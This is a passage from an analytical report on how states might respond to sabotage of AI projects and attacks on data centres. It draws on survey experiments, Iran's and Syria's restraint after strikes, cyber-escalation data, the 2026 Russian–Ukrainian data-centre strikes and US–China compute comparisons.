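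The people who advise governments may be readier to act than the public. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no stated sponsor, using either cyber means or armed force. After cyberattacks, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5.0 per cent after armed attacks.

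The gap is partly a result of the scoring. Any armed reply to a cyberattack counted as escalation, while a cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army had no higher option to choose. But cadets escalated 54 per cent of the time after a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, more than the 43 per cent that random choice would have produced.

Even so, the cadets mostly wanted limited replies. 27 per cent favoured an armed attack on Iran if its army was responsible, but only 7 per cent did if the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored. Many cited proportionality and deterrence as their reasons. Cadets have never had to make such a decision, and the scenario concerned four soldiers in Somalia, not a national AI project. Still, the results suggest that members of the armed forces may press for some reply, but not necessarily a large one.

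### Iran's nuclear programme and the effect of bombing it

Iran's government spent years turning its nuclear programme into a source of national pride. It celebrates a National Nuclear Technology Day every April and honours assassinated nuclear scientists as martyrs. When Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025, they damaged something the government had told its citizens it would defend.

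Iran's official response mixed patriotism with reassurance. The supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, declared victory and said the American strikes had achieved nothing significant, though his foreign minister admitted serious damage. In July, at his first public appearance since the war, Khamenei asked a religious singer to perform the patriotic song "Ey Iran", an unusual choice for a government that normally puts Islam before nationalism. The missiles fired at Al Udeid fit the same pattern, because the government could show them on television.

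Polls are a weak guide to whether any of this won people over. Telephone polls probably make the Iranian government look more popular than it is, because respondents have to tell a stranger what they think of a government that imprisons its critics. Online surveys run from abroad give respondents more protection, but they depend on volunteers, many of whom need special software to get around censorship, and such volunteers are probably more hostile to the government than average. Pollsters can adjust either kind of sample for age, education and region, but they have no good way to adjust for people's fear of the government.

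Iranians' actions are better evidence. The bombing in June 2025 did not set off an uprising, although Israel's prime minister had urged Iranians to rise against their rulers. People may have rallied behind the government, or they may have been sheltering from bombs and afraid of the police. At the end of December, mass protests broke out after the currency collapsed, and the security forces killed large numbers of people while suppressing them. Any rally in June was therefore too narrow or too brief to prevent a revolt about six months later.

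The war that began in February 2026 did not bring down Iran's government either. At the end of November its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, was still threatening the United States on American television. Its survival is weak evidence of popularity, because a government can lose most of its public support and still keep its soldiers' loyalty. There is also no way to separate the effect of the strikes from that of the killings a few weeks earlier. The bombing seems to have weakened the government's claim to protect the country without destroying its means of coercion.

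Retaliation is hard to predict when a government has little popular support, because it has less to gain from pleasing the public but more to fear from looking weak in front of the officers who keep it in power. Iran's visible replies are consistent with either motive.

### Whether Americans would rally around a data centre

Many Americans welcomed Rezaei's threat of 30 November 2026, which included AI data centres in the Middle East among its targets. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes many viral posts asking Iran to carry it out, some of which gave the locations of data centres near the writers' homes. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that users suggested targets in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana.

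These posts were mostly jokes, and viral posts are a poor sample of public opinion. Landymore attributes them to hostility to AI, weariness with war and the dark humour of the internet. Votes are much stronger evidence of what people think about data centres. In the November midterm elections, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict AI data centres, and Democratic challengers who campaigned against new construction won seats in several states. Polls before the elections found that 57 per cent of Americans considered AI bad for society.

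Iranians probably would not vote town by town to restrict their nuclear programme, even if their government allowed it. The programme belongs to the state, which has presented it as a national achievement made against foreign opposition. Most American data centres belong to private companies, and many of their neighbours associate them with local disruption. If one were bombed, an American president could not count on the public feeling much attachment to it. A Chinese leader might find public support easier to win, since the Chinese government has made leadership in AI a national goal.

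But people who vote against a data centre would not necessarily accept a foreign attack on it. In the experiment on military planes, respondents became angry when a rival caused an American's death, not because they valued the aircraft. The attack and collision scenarios made them attach more importance to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. A missile that killed technicians in Texas would probably have a similar effect, including on some of the people who had made the jokes. Disrupted services, like those after the Yandex strikes, could also anger people.

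Americans seem least likely to demand retaliation for an attack that kills nobody and leaves ordinary services running. Putting data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would save lives and would therefore also leave the attacked government freer to choose a limited reply. But a rival who expects little public anger may think the attack is safer to carry out.

### How much of the pressure governments create themselves

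Some scholars think governments largely control public pressure. Officials decide what information to release, and can describe sabotage as an accident or keep quiet about it. On this view, a leader who says public anger forced him to act has usually helped create that anger.

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a 2015 survey experiment in China to study how leaders could make concessions easier in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, or pointing to the economic costs of war. Military threats from the United States could make the public more hostile and concessions harder. An attacker that follows sabotage with a public warning not to retaliate may therefore make retaliation more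 likely.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, also found that official language affects public approval. They ran two survey experiments in China, one about an imagined crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, so audience costs can exist without elections. Yet they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats not backed by action, and responded well to propaganda that linked restraint now to success later. If China threatened "serious consequences" after an attack on an AI project, this would thus leave the government freer to hold back than an explicit threat of force.

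Democratic leaders also have some freedom in how they respond. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked people to judge a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Respondents considered even a brief and inconsequential cyberattack forceful enough to satisfy a president's earlier threat. A leader who has publicly threatened force could therefore follow through with a cyberattack that does almost no damage. However, the public has to know about the attack, which gives up much of the secrecy that makes cyberattacks attractive.

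Governments sometimes want public pressure. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* examines why authoritarian states play up crises and embarrassing incidents they could have ignored, and considers motives such as mobilising supporters at home and sending a signal abroad. Weiss (2013) explains in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* how protests can send such a signal. Protests can endanger an authoritarian government and are hard to repress once they start, so allowing one shows foreigners that the government is accepting a risk at home.

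Survey experiments probably exaggerate how easily a government can calm the public. Respondents read one official message about an imaginary event, with no rival politicians, leaked footage or funerals. Some Chinese respondents may also say they approve of whatever the government did because that is the safe answer. Even so, the evidence suggests that governments have wide freedom to choose their response after covert sabotage, when they control most of the facts and nobody has died. The evidence for such freedom is much weaker after an open strike that kills people, and weakest if the leader had already promised a specific reply.

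Predicting a government's response requires reading what it said before the attack as closely as what it says afterwards. In the first days, a government that calls the damage a technical fault and keeps crowds away from the attacker's embassy is probably trying to keep the option of doing little. It gives up that option if it names the dead on television and lets the crowds gather.

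## Absorbing the attack without striking back

A government that does nothing visible after an attack may be too weak to hit back, unsure who did it, or afraid that a reply would start a larger war. It may also expect to recover what it lost, and decide that a delay doesn't justify the large risk of retaliating. These reasons look the same to outsiders, but some last longer than others. Weakness can last for years, but a government that is unsure who attacked it may find out from a single intercepted phone call.

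### Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 1981

In April 2007 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the White House that Syria had almost finished a secret nuclear reactor in the desert with North Korean help, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* puts its alleged capacity at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Syria has consistently denied that the site was a reactor. After the attack, it quietly protested that Israel had violated its airspace but otherwise said very little.

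President Bashar al-Assad waited until 1 October to give a fuller account. RUSI's *Israeli Attack on Syria* records that he told the BBC that Israel had hit a military construction site and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate. No Syrian military reply to the raid is publicly known. If Israel had destroyed only an unfinished army building, Syria had lost little worth avenging. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence* adds that Assad had hidden the project from nearly all his senior officers. Few people in Damascus therefore knew enough about the loss to press him to avenge it.

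Israel's own silence made it easier for Syria to stay silent. George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted to avoid anything that might "force Assad to retaliate". The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* reports that a former Olmert aide confirmed this. According to Ynet, Israel's defence establishment later used the same argument to persuade the High Court to keep the operation secret, although the judges grew more sceptical over the years. Israel admitted the strike only in 2018. JNS's *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor* links the long silence to fear of another war so soon after the 2006 Lebanon war.

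All of this describes what Israelis and Americans thought Assad was thinking. He may have held back because Syria would have lost a war, in which case Israel's silence made little difference. Keeping the attack quiet also depended on the site being remote and serving no customers. Two governments could also keep quiet about a corrupted training run, but not about a burning data centre that handles a country's card payments.

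Iraq did not respond to the bombing of Osirak with force either, even though Israel announced the attack almost at once. Iraq had been at war with Iran for nearly nine months and shared no border with Israel. It took its case to the United Nations Security Council, which condemned the strike and declared Iraq entitled to redress. Iraq then rebuilt its nuclear programme in secret. It did fire missiles at Israel ten years later, during the Gulf War, but mainly to draw Israel into that war and split the coalition against Iraq.

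### Iran after 26 October 2024

Israel's strike of 26 October 2024 was the largest military attack on Iranian territory since the Iran–Iraq war, according to *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities* (Grajewski, 2024). Israel was responding to the ballistic missiles Iran had fired on 1 October. Under American pressure, it did not strike Iran's nuclear sites, and a US official said the attack should end the direct exchange of fire (Arms Control Association, *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*). Iran could therefore stop fighting without having lost its most valuable programme.

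In the first hours, the government's supporters played the attack down and the commanders of the Revolutionary Guards said nothing. Khamenei then said that people should neither downplay nor exaggerate it, according to GZERO Media's *Iran keeps cards close to its chest after Israeli attack*. He left the decision on how to respond to the Supreme National Security Council and the government, which Iran International's *Khamenei seeks to avoid responsibility for potential war with Israel* interprets as a way to escape blame for the outcome. Hardliners, meanwhile, were demanding a quick reply and had already named it "True Promise 3", after Iran's two earlier missile attacks.

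For a week or so, Iran seemed likely to retaliate. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, November 2, 2024* (2024) cites a report that Khamenei had ordered preparations on 29 October. On 2 November he promised a "tooth-breaking response", and a member of parliament claimed that the council had agreed on military action. After Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Iran reportedly postponed the operation (Latin Times' *Iran Abandons Plan to Strike Israel After Trump Victory* (2024), citing Sky News). Later that month, Iran International reported, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a calculated reply would still come under the right circumstances. It had not come by June 2025, when Israel attacked again. Iran named the missile attacks it launched in that war True Promise 3.

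Iran seems to have put off its reply until later events made it moot, without ever announcing that it would hold back. Such delays make restraint hard to forecast, because the same government also waited after Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran in July 2024, then fired nearly 200 missiles two months later. A few quiet weeks and a threat without a date are therefore both weak evidence of whether a state has decided to absorb an attack.

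### How often states answer cyberattacks

In a paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used a dataset they maintain with Ryan Maness, which covers 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. The target replied with a cyber operation within a year in 89 cases, about a third. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and another 25 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. No reply scored above 6 on a ten-point severity scale, where scores of 7 or more mean lasting national damage or deaths.

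States may have answered some of the other two-thirds outside cyberspace, since the count excludes replies such as sanctions and criminal charges, which the United States has often preferred. Most of the operations were also fairly mild. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that in a later version of the data, with 433 incidents up to 2020, 61 per cent were espionage and 28 per cent were simple disruptions. Only 10.7 per cent, or about 46 incidents, were attempts to degrade or destroy something, and these are the ones that resemble sabotage of an AI project.

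As late as March 2022 Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, observed in War on the Rocks that no state had yet answered a rival's cyberattack with physical force. But 46 attacks without an armed reply are too few to rule one out. Even in a random sample of that size, the true rate of armed replies could be as high as about 6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). These attacks are not a random sample, because attackers presumably choose attacks they expect the victim to tolerate. Jon Lindsay, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on earlier work with the data, criticised their restriction to pairs of established rivals. The data also contain only what became public. Researchers disagree on how to recognise escalation, and *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) finds that they rarely measure it by transparent, reproducible rules.

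### What players and survey respondents did

War games let researchers study larger attacks than have occurred in reality. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyses six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, played by 150 to 200 American officials and experts. The enemy launched large cyberattacks, and in some cases the effects on allied countries were comparable to those of nuclear weapons. The organisers told the players who was responsible, but no American team responded to the cyberattacks in any of the games.

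The players were also reluctant to use cyberattacks themselves, and in five games did so only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. Many feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war, even though they had just ignored several. In the sixth game, a leader who was very willing to take risks attacked early with cyber weapons and followed up with a large conventional offensive. Schneider suggests that the restraint may be specific to the United States, which can ignore a cyberattack because its conventional and nuclear forces are so strong. A weaker state, or one facing an equal, might feel less secure.

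Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who published a study of these thresholds in 2019, also tested the public's view, using a survey experiment rather than a war game. As they explain in Good Authority, almost 1,100 Americans recruited online read about an attack on critical infrastructure. When the attack killed thousands of people, many supported air strikes even after a cyberattack (42 per cent, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one). Deaths erased that gap in the railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues, perhaps because its news clips made the deaths feel more real than a written description would.

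Another experiment suggests that some of this restraint is a preference for a milder weapon. In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) ran war games between equally powerful rivals and varied both the attack and the replies available. Players who could not reply with a cyberattack chose more conventional, escalatory actions than those who could, even when the original attack had been a cyberattack. A government may therefore hold back from missiles because it can use a cyberattack instead, and sabotaging a government without good hackers may be more dangerous than its weakness suggests.

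### Why cyberattacks rarely escalate, and when they might

*Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (Erica and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) gives several reasons why states often absorb cyberattacks without striking back. A state cannot easily have a damaging cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate, and the damage is usually limited. Secrecy gives leaders time to calm down. A state that uses its access to an enemy's network to cause damage may also lose the intelligence it gets from that access. The Lonergans make an exception for attacks that threaten nuclear command systems, because a state that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons may escalate by mistake.

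Most of this seems to apply to AI sabotage. A government with a spy inside a rival's laboratory might well prefer to keep reading the laboratory's results rather than strike back. But the point about limited damage does not apply if losing a few months could decide a race.

Others doubt that calm in ordinary times reliably predicts calm in a crisis. Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argue that cyber operations have relieved pressure between states since the end of the Cold War, but could have the opposite effect in an acute crisis. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, notes that no two equally matched nuclear powers have ever used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. He also warns that governments are more likely to find an accident suspicious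 during a crisis. If an AI project's training run failed during a standoff over Taiwan, the government might suspect sabotage and be less willing to hold back.

### What lost time costs in an AI race

Suppose the leading state is eight months ahead of its rival and sabotage sets it back three months. It is still five months ahead, so it has good reason not to risk a war by retaliating. Three such attacks would put it a month behind, so by the third it may no longer be able to hold back.

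How easily a state can absorb an attack also depends on the kind of damage. Engineers can usually restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, but a state that loses a large data centre has to replace the chips, the building and perhaps the power supply. The attacks that are easiest to deny, such as corrupting a training run, therefore tend to be the cheapest to recover from, unless the corruption goes unnoticed for so long that the saved copies are corrupted too.

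The importance of falling behind depends on whether a state can catch up. If methods spread quickly, the state in second place will have much the same system a few months later. But if advanced AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, a short lead could grow until nobody can close it.

A rough rule shows how these assumptions combine. Let *q* be the amount by which the attack raises the chance that the rival gains a lasting lead. Let *r* be the share of that added danger that retaliation would remove, by slowing the rival or deterring further attacks. Let *w* be the chance that retaliation starts a war. A government that considers such a war exactly as bad as the rival's lasting lead, and ignores everything else, should retaliate if

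*q* × *r* > *w*.

Suppose *w* is 5 per cent. If the state can recover the lost time, *q* might be 2 per cent, and even a perfectly effective reply is not worth the risk. If a few months decide the race, *q* might be 40 per cent, and retaliation is worthwhile if it removes more than an eighth of the added danger. But a government that thinks a war would be ten times worse than losing the race should still not retaliate, because *q* × *r* would have to exceed 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and governments would disagree about all of them.

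The term *r* is the easiest to forget. Retaliation that satisfies the public may still leave the attacked state as far behind as before. Bombing an air base does not restore a lost training run, and punishing a saboteur in third place does not slow down the competitor in second.

Governments act on what they believe about the AI race, even if they are wrong. Healey argued in 2022 that Russia had less reason to avoid disrupting Western economies once it was cut off from them. Leaders who believe that second place in AI means permanent subordination would likewise have little to lose by retaliating. If they have said for years that they believe this, an attacker should not rely on them to hold back.

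### Whether restraint invites the next attack

The usual objection to absorbing an attack is that the attacker learns it can attack again. Sukin and Hedgecock write that a victim that backs down after a deniable attack may signal that the aggressor can act freely below a certain threshold. An AI project is especially vulnerable to repeated attacks because small delays add up.

Neither Iran nor Syria is a good test of whether leaving an attack unanswered invites another. Iran did not retaliate for Israel's October 2024 strike, and less than eight months later Israel launched a far larger attack that included the nuclear sites it had previously spared. But Iran had retaliated openly twice in 2024, and that hadn't protected it either. Grajewski judges that its direct strikes on Israel, meant to establish deterrence, largely backfired. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues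 that as Iran's security deteriorated in 2024, the nuclear programme itself invited attack. Israel therefore had strong reasons to strike in June 2025 even if Iran had retaliated for the October strike. In Syria's case, Israel had no second reactor to bomb.

There is little evidence, at least in cyberspace, that retaliating would have worked better. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 11 of the 272 operations, about 4 per cent, produced even a temporary political concession, and all 11 were combined with other pressure such as sanctions or military threats. They conclude that cyberattacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. If they are right, a state that doesn't respond in kind loses less deterrence than the objection assumes.

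A state that doesn't strike back gains time, which Iraq used to rebuild. An attacked AI project could use that time to copy its model weights to safer places, spread out its compute and finish investigating the attack, while keeping the option of retaliating later. But time doesn't help a state that stays just as vulnerable, as Iran did when its air defences failed again in June 2025. Waiting can even hurt the state if its rival uses the same months to pull ahead.

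An attacked state is probably still holding back if its officials describe the loss as small, leave the decision to a committee and set no date for a reply. Its restraint is less likely to last if a second attack does more damage than the first, or if the attacker starts to boast, which removes the state's excuse for silence. In an AI race, the state could also abandon restraint without another attack, as soon as its rival announces a model that the state had expected to build first.

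## Replying in kind against data centres and AI firms

Ukraine replied in kind after about three weeks of Russian strikes on its data centres. On 8 October 2026 its drones set fire to the Yandex site at Sasovo. "We hit back," President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that evening, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a state answering attacks on its computing with attacks on the enemy's, although Ukraine had lost internet providers and web hosts rather than an AI project.

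### The exchange of strikes

For most of the war, neither Russia nor Ukraine systematically bombed the other's data centres. *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (Myronyshena, 2026) quotes a pro-war Russian commentator who called this an informal red line and blamed Vladimir Putin for crossing it first. Russia had hit the De Novo data centre in Kyiv by 18 September, according to *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A strike on 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 Kyiv households. By 8 October, Meduza had counted at least eight companies whose data centres Russia had damaged or destroyed since late September.

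The Institute for the Study of War thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia's Defence Ministry justified the strikes by saying the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's forces. A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports. The caption suggests that cutting off civilians was at least part of the aim.

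Ukraine then hit five sites in eleven days. The dates below come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The Kaluga figures come from the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, as reported in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). A Ukrainian open-source group, which Feoktistov (2026) cites in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, estimated the fire damage at Sasovo.

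| Date | Site | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Complete shutdown; fire destroyed about a third of the site |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action at the company's largest site (63 megawatts) |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Hit while still under construction |
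| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Company has said little about the damage |

More than 30 Yandex services went down temporarily, and some commercial courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex suggested that its cloud customers move to competitors, including VK Cloud. Within about a week, Ukraine had also struck a data centre belonging to VK's social network.

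Nobody was hurt at the three Yandex sites. In the same remarks on 8 October, Zelensky spoke of Russian strikes on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people. Striking data centres in return let him show Ukrainians that Russia was suffering damage for its attacks, without killing Russian civilians. It was also easy to justify, because Russia had already targeted such buildings.

Cloud services recovered faster than the damaged data centres. By 10 November Yandex had restored access to about 97 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper reports that the damaged facilities made up roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity and cites an estimate of up to six months for full repairs.

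### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Outside experts and Yandex disagree about the damage to the company's AI work. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), four computing specialists interviewed by the Russian outlet T-invariant were all convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

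On 26 October, eleven days after that article, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and would continue training language models at new locations. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) and Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) both repeat the company's statement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

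The specialists were apparently judging from a distance. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it has good reason to play down the loss because it has customers to keep. Even by the company's account, the supercomputers had stopped. On 26 October it was still talking about bringing them back online, so the two at Sasovo had done no training for at least 18 days. If Yandex releases a large new model in the next year or so, its account will seem much more credible.

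The strikes barely affected the global AI race in either case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 design that Russia would still struggle to replace. The most powerful of them, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world before the 2022 invasion and had been falling behind for years before a drone reached Sasovo. By June 2026 it ranked 101st.

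Ukraine may not know whether it set Russia's AI training back by a few weeks or a few years. This makes it hard for a government to keep a reply proportionate, because it can count the buildings it has hit but can't tell how much work it has stopped. A victim that proves its computers survived also tells the attacker that there is something left to hit.

### Whether the Russian strikes stopped

On 19 October, the day after the St Petersburg strike, a Russian ballistic missile damaged a Datagroup data centre in Ukraine beyond repair, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). It was the second Datagroup site that Russia had hit. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) used Russian Defence Ministry reports to count strikes on five data centres on six occasions in October, some of them in Odesa and Mykolaiv. On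 7 December the ministry announced another strike, on an Ukrtelecom site in Kharkiv, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026).

It is much less clear whether the pace of the strikes changed, because the available counts use different methods. Meduza counted eight companies that had suffered damage in a few weeks up to 8 October, while Sputnik counted five sites in all of October and included only the strikes that the ministry chose to announce. The apparent slowdown may come from that difference. Nobody seems to have published a count that uses one method for the whole period. Ukraine's reply did not end the Russian campaign, but the evidence cannot show whether Russia would have hit more sites without that reply.

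Tetiana Trach, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War whom Myronyshena interviewed, thinks that Russian data centres are more vulnerable and that Russia appears willing to accept the risk. A government already fighting a long war may care more about hurting its enemy than about its own losses. The same reply might have deterred the attacker more in peacetime, when it would have had more to lose by continuing.

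Ukraine's range of targets also widened, from an internet company with AI supercomputers to a bank and then a social network. A widening range is a sign that a reply in kind is turning into a general campaign. Disagreement over what data centres are for is another warning sign. Russia's Defence Ministry called Ukraine's data centres military, while a Foreign Ministry envoy called Russia's civilian and the attacks on them terrorist, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыты мотивы ударов ВСУ по российским дата-центрам* (2026). If neither side accepts that the other's reply matched the original attack, each will think it is entitled to attack again.

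### Why Russia had more to lose

DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, traces the difference to decisions both countries had made years earlier. In the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud providers, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, and Western sanctions then also made foreign hosting hard to use. More than 50,000 businesses ended up on Yandex's cloud. The company had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three in four days.

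Ukraine's internet is also less centralised. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told Myronyshena that Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously to have much effect. Datagroup kept serving its customers from backup sites after both attacks. Smaller providers did worse, and the strike on the Cosmonova data centre took several television channels off the air.

The Russian state was less exposed than the public. DIESL found that only about 5 per cent of Russian public-sector internet domains in its sample depended directly on Yandex, although others may depend on it through intermediaries. Ukraine's reply therefore mostly affected businesses and their customers, who had no say in bombing Kyiv. Some of those businesses are now looking for data centre space in Kazakhstan, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity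 after Ukrainian strikes* (2026), but the law on personal data limits what they can move.

An AI project could copy only part of Ukraine's solution. It can store model weights and training data on a friendly country's servers for very little money, but the state loses full control of any chips it keeps abroad.

### Trading one site for another

Suppose state A has 100 units of compute split evenly among 10 sites, and state B has 20 units split evenly among 20 sites. If each state destroys one of the other's sites, A loses 10 units and B loses 1.

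| Sites lost by each state | A's compute | B's compute | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | A, by 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 90 | 19 | A, by 4.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | A, by 3.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | A, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | B, narrowly |

After nine rounds B is ahead, although it has lost nearly half of its compute. A could prevent this by destroying more than one of B's sites for every site it loses. Destroying two would keep its lead at 5 to 1, and destroying ten would take away as many units of compute as A lost. B would see either as escalation, because A would be destroying more buildings than it lost.

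A's lead shrinks because it has fewer sites than B, so each site holds a larger share of its units (a tenth, against a twentieth for B). If A's 100 units were spread over 20 sites, it would still lose five times as many units as B in each round, but its lead would stay at 5 to 1. Real sites also differ in size, and an attacker would presumably prefer the big ones, so a country with one giant site is more exposed than it would be if its sites were all the same size.

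### The United States and China

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye, who work with the AI computing research group Epoch AI, used satellite images and chip sales to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

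If the United States lost Colossus 2 and China lost Horinger, the United States would thus lose about 14 times as much compute as China. The ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to about 30, depending on where Horinger's true size falls within the interval. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the United States would not have a much bigger target in China.

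As a share of each country's compute, however, the two losses may be similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. On these figures, Colossus 2 has about 9 per cent of American compute. Its true share is probably well below that, because the world total has been more than tripling every year and the estimate is already out of date. Horinger had taken about 11 per cent of the stock of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips by August, but its share of all Chinese compute must also be smaller, because China has other chips. The 14-to-1 ratio may mostly reflect that the United States has more compute, rather than that it has put a larger share of it in one place.

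Counts of data centres are inconclusive. The AI Index lists 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That would leave China with fewer than 550, yet *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks over 1,000 there. The two counts must use different definitions of a data centre, and most of the buildings in either probably couldn't train a leading model. By power, the paper puts the United States at 56 gigawatts and China at 24.

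How long a loss would last also matters. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several American companies have held it. Losing today's largest site could be a disaster for its owner but set the country back for less time. China can build a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but export controls limit the chips it can install.

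On these numbers, a Chinese planner could reasonably hope that a site-for-site exchange would favour China, but could not count on it. An American planner could reasonably fear the same outcome and might therefore prefer another reply. To reason this way, both would have to ignore that missile strikes on each other's territory would be a war between nuclear powers, which matters much more than the ratio.

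### Who defends a private data centre

Most of the targets in this exchange belonged to companies, which cannot shoot down missiles, but Russia still puts much of the responsibility for protecting them on their owners. Feoktistov reports that the state can seize the businesses of owners who fail to protect their data centres from drones. After the Yandex strikes, the digital minister promised to secure the company's other facilities with the Defence Ministry's help. But Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defence for a country of its size.

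American companies would face the same difficulty in a milder form. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written after Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf, argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably assure customers there that such disruptions won't happen again. The companies can offer backups in other regions, but these do not replace an AI company's lost chips.

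Companies can't do much to retaliate either. American law generally forbids a company to break into an attacker's computers, even if the attacker broke in first. The decision to retaliate belongs to a government that may value the company less than the company values itself, and may know less about the damage. Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte all said little in public about their losses. If an AI company is equally guarded with its own government after covert sabotage, officials could choose a response without knowing what damage was done.

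Striking a company can also harm countries outside the conflict. When Yandex's data centres failed, so did taxi and food delivery apps in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. The leading American AI companies have customers worldwide, including in countries that are China's friends and trading partners. Even if China intended its reply to be strictly in kind, it could anger governments whose support it wants.

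Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects that data centres will almost certainly become targets in conflicts short of war. Some companies already take part in these attacks. Fire Point, which makes the drones that hit Kaluga, announced the result on its Telegram channel. An attacked state could regard such a company as a fair target when it retaliates.

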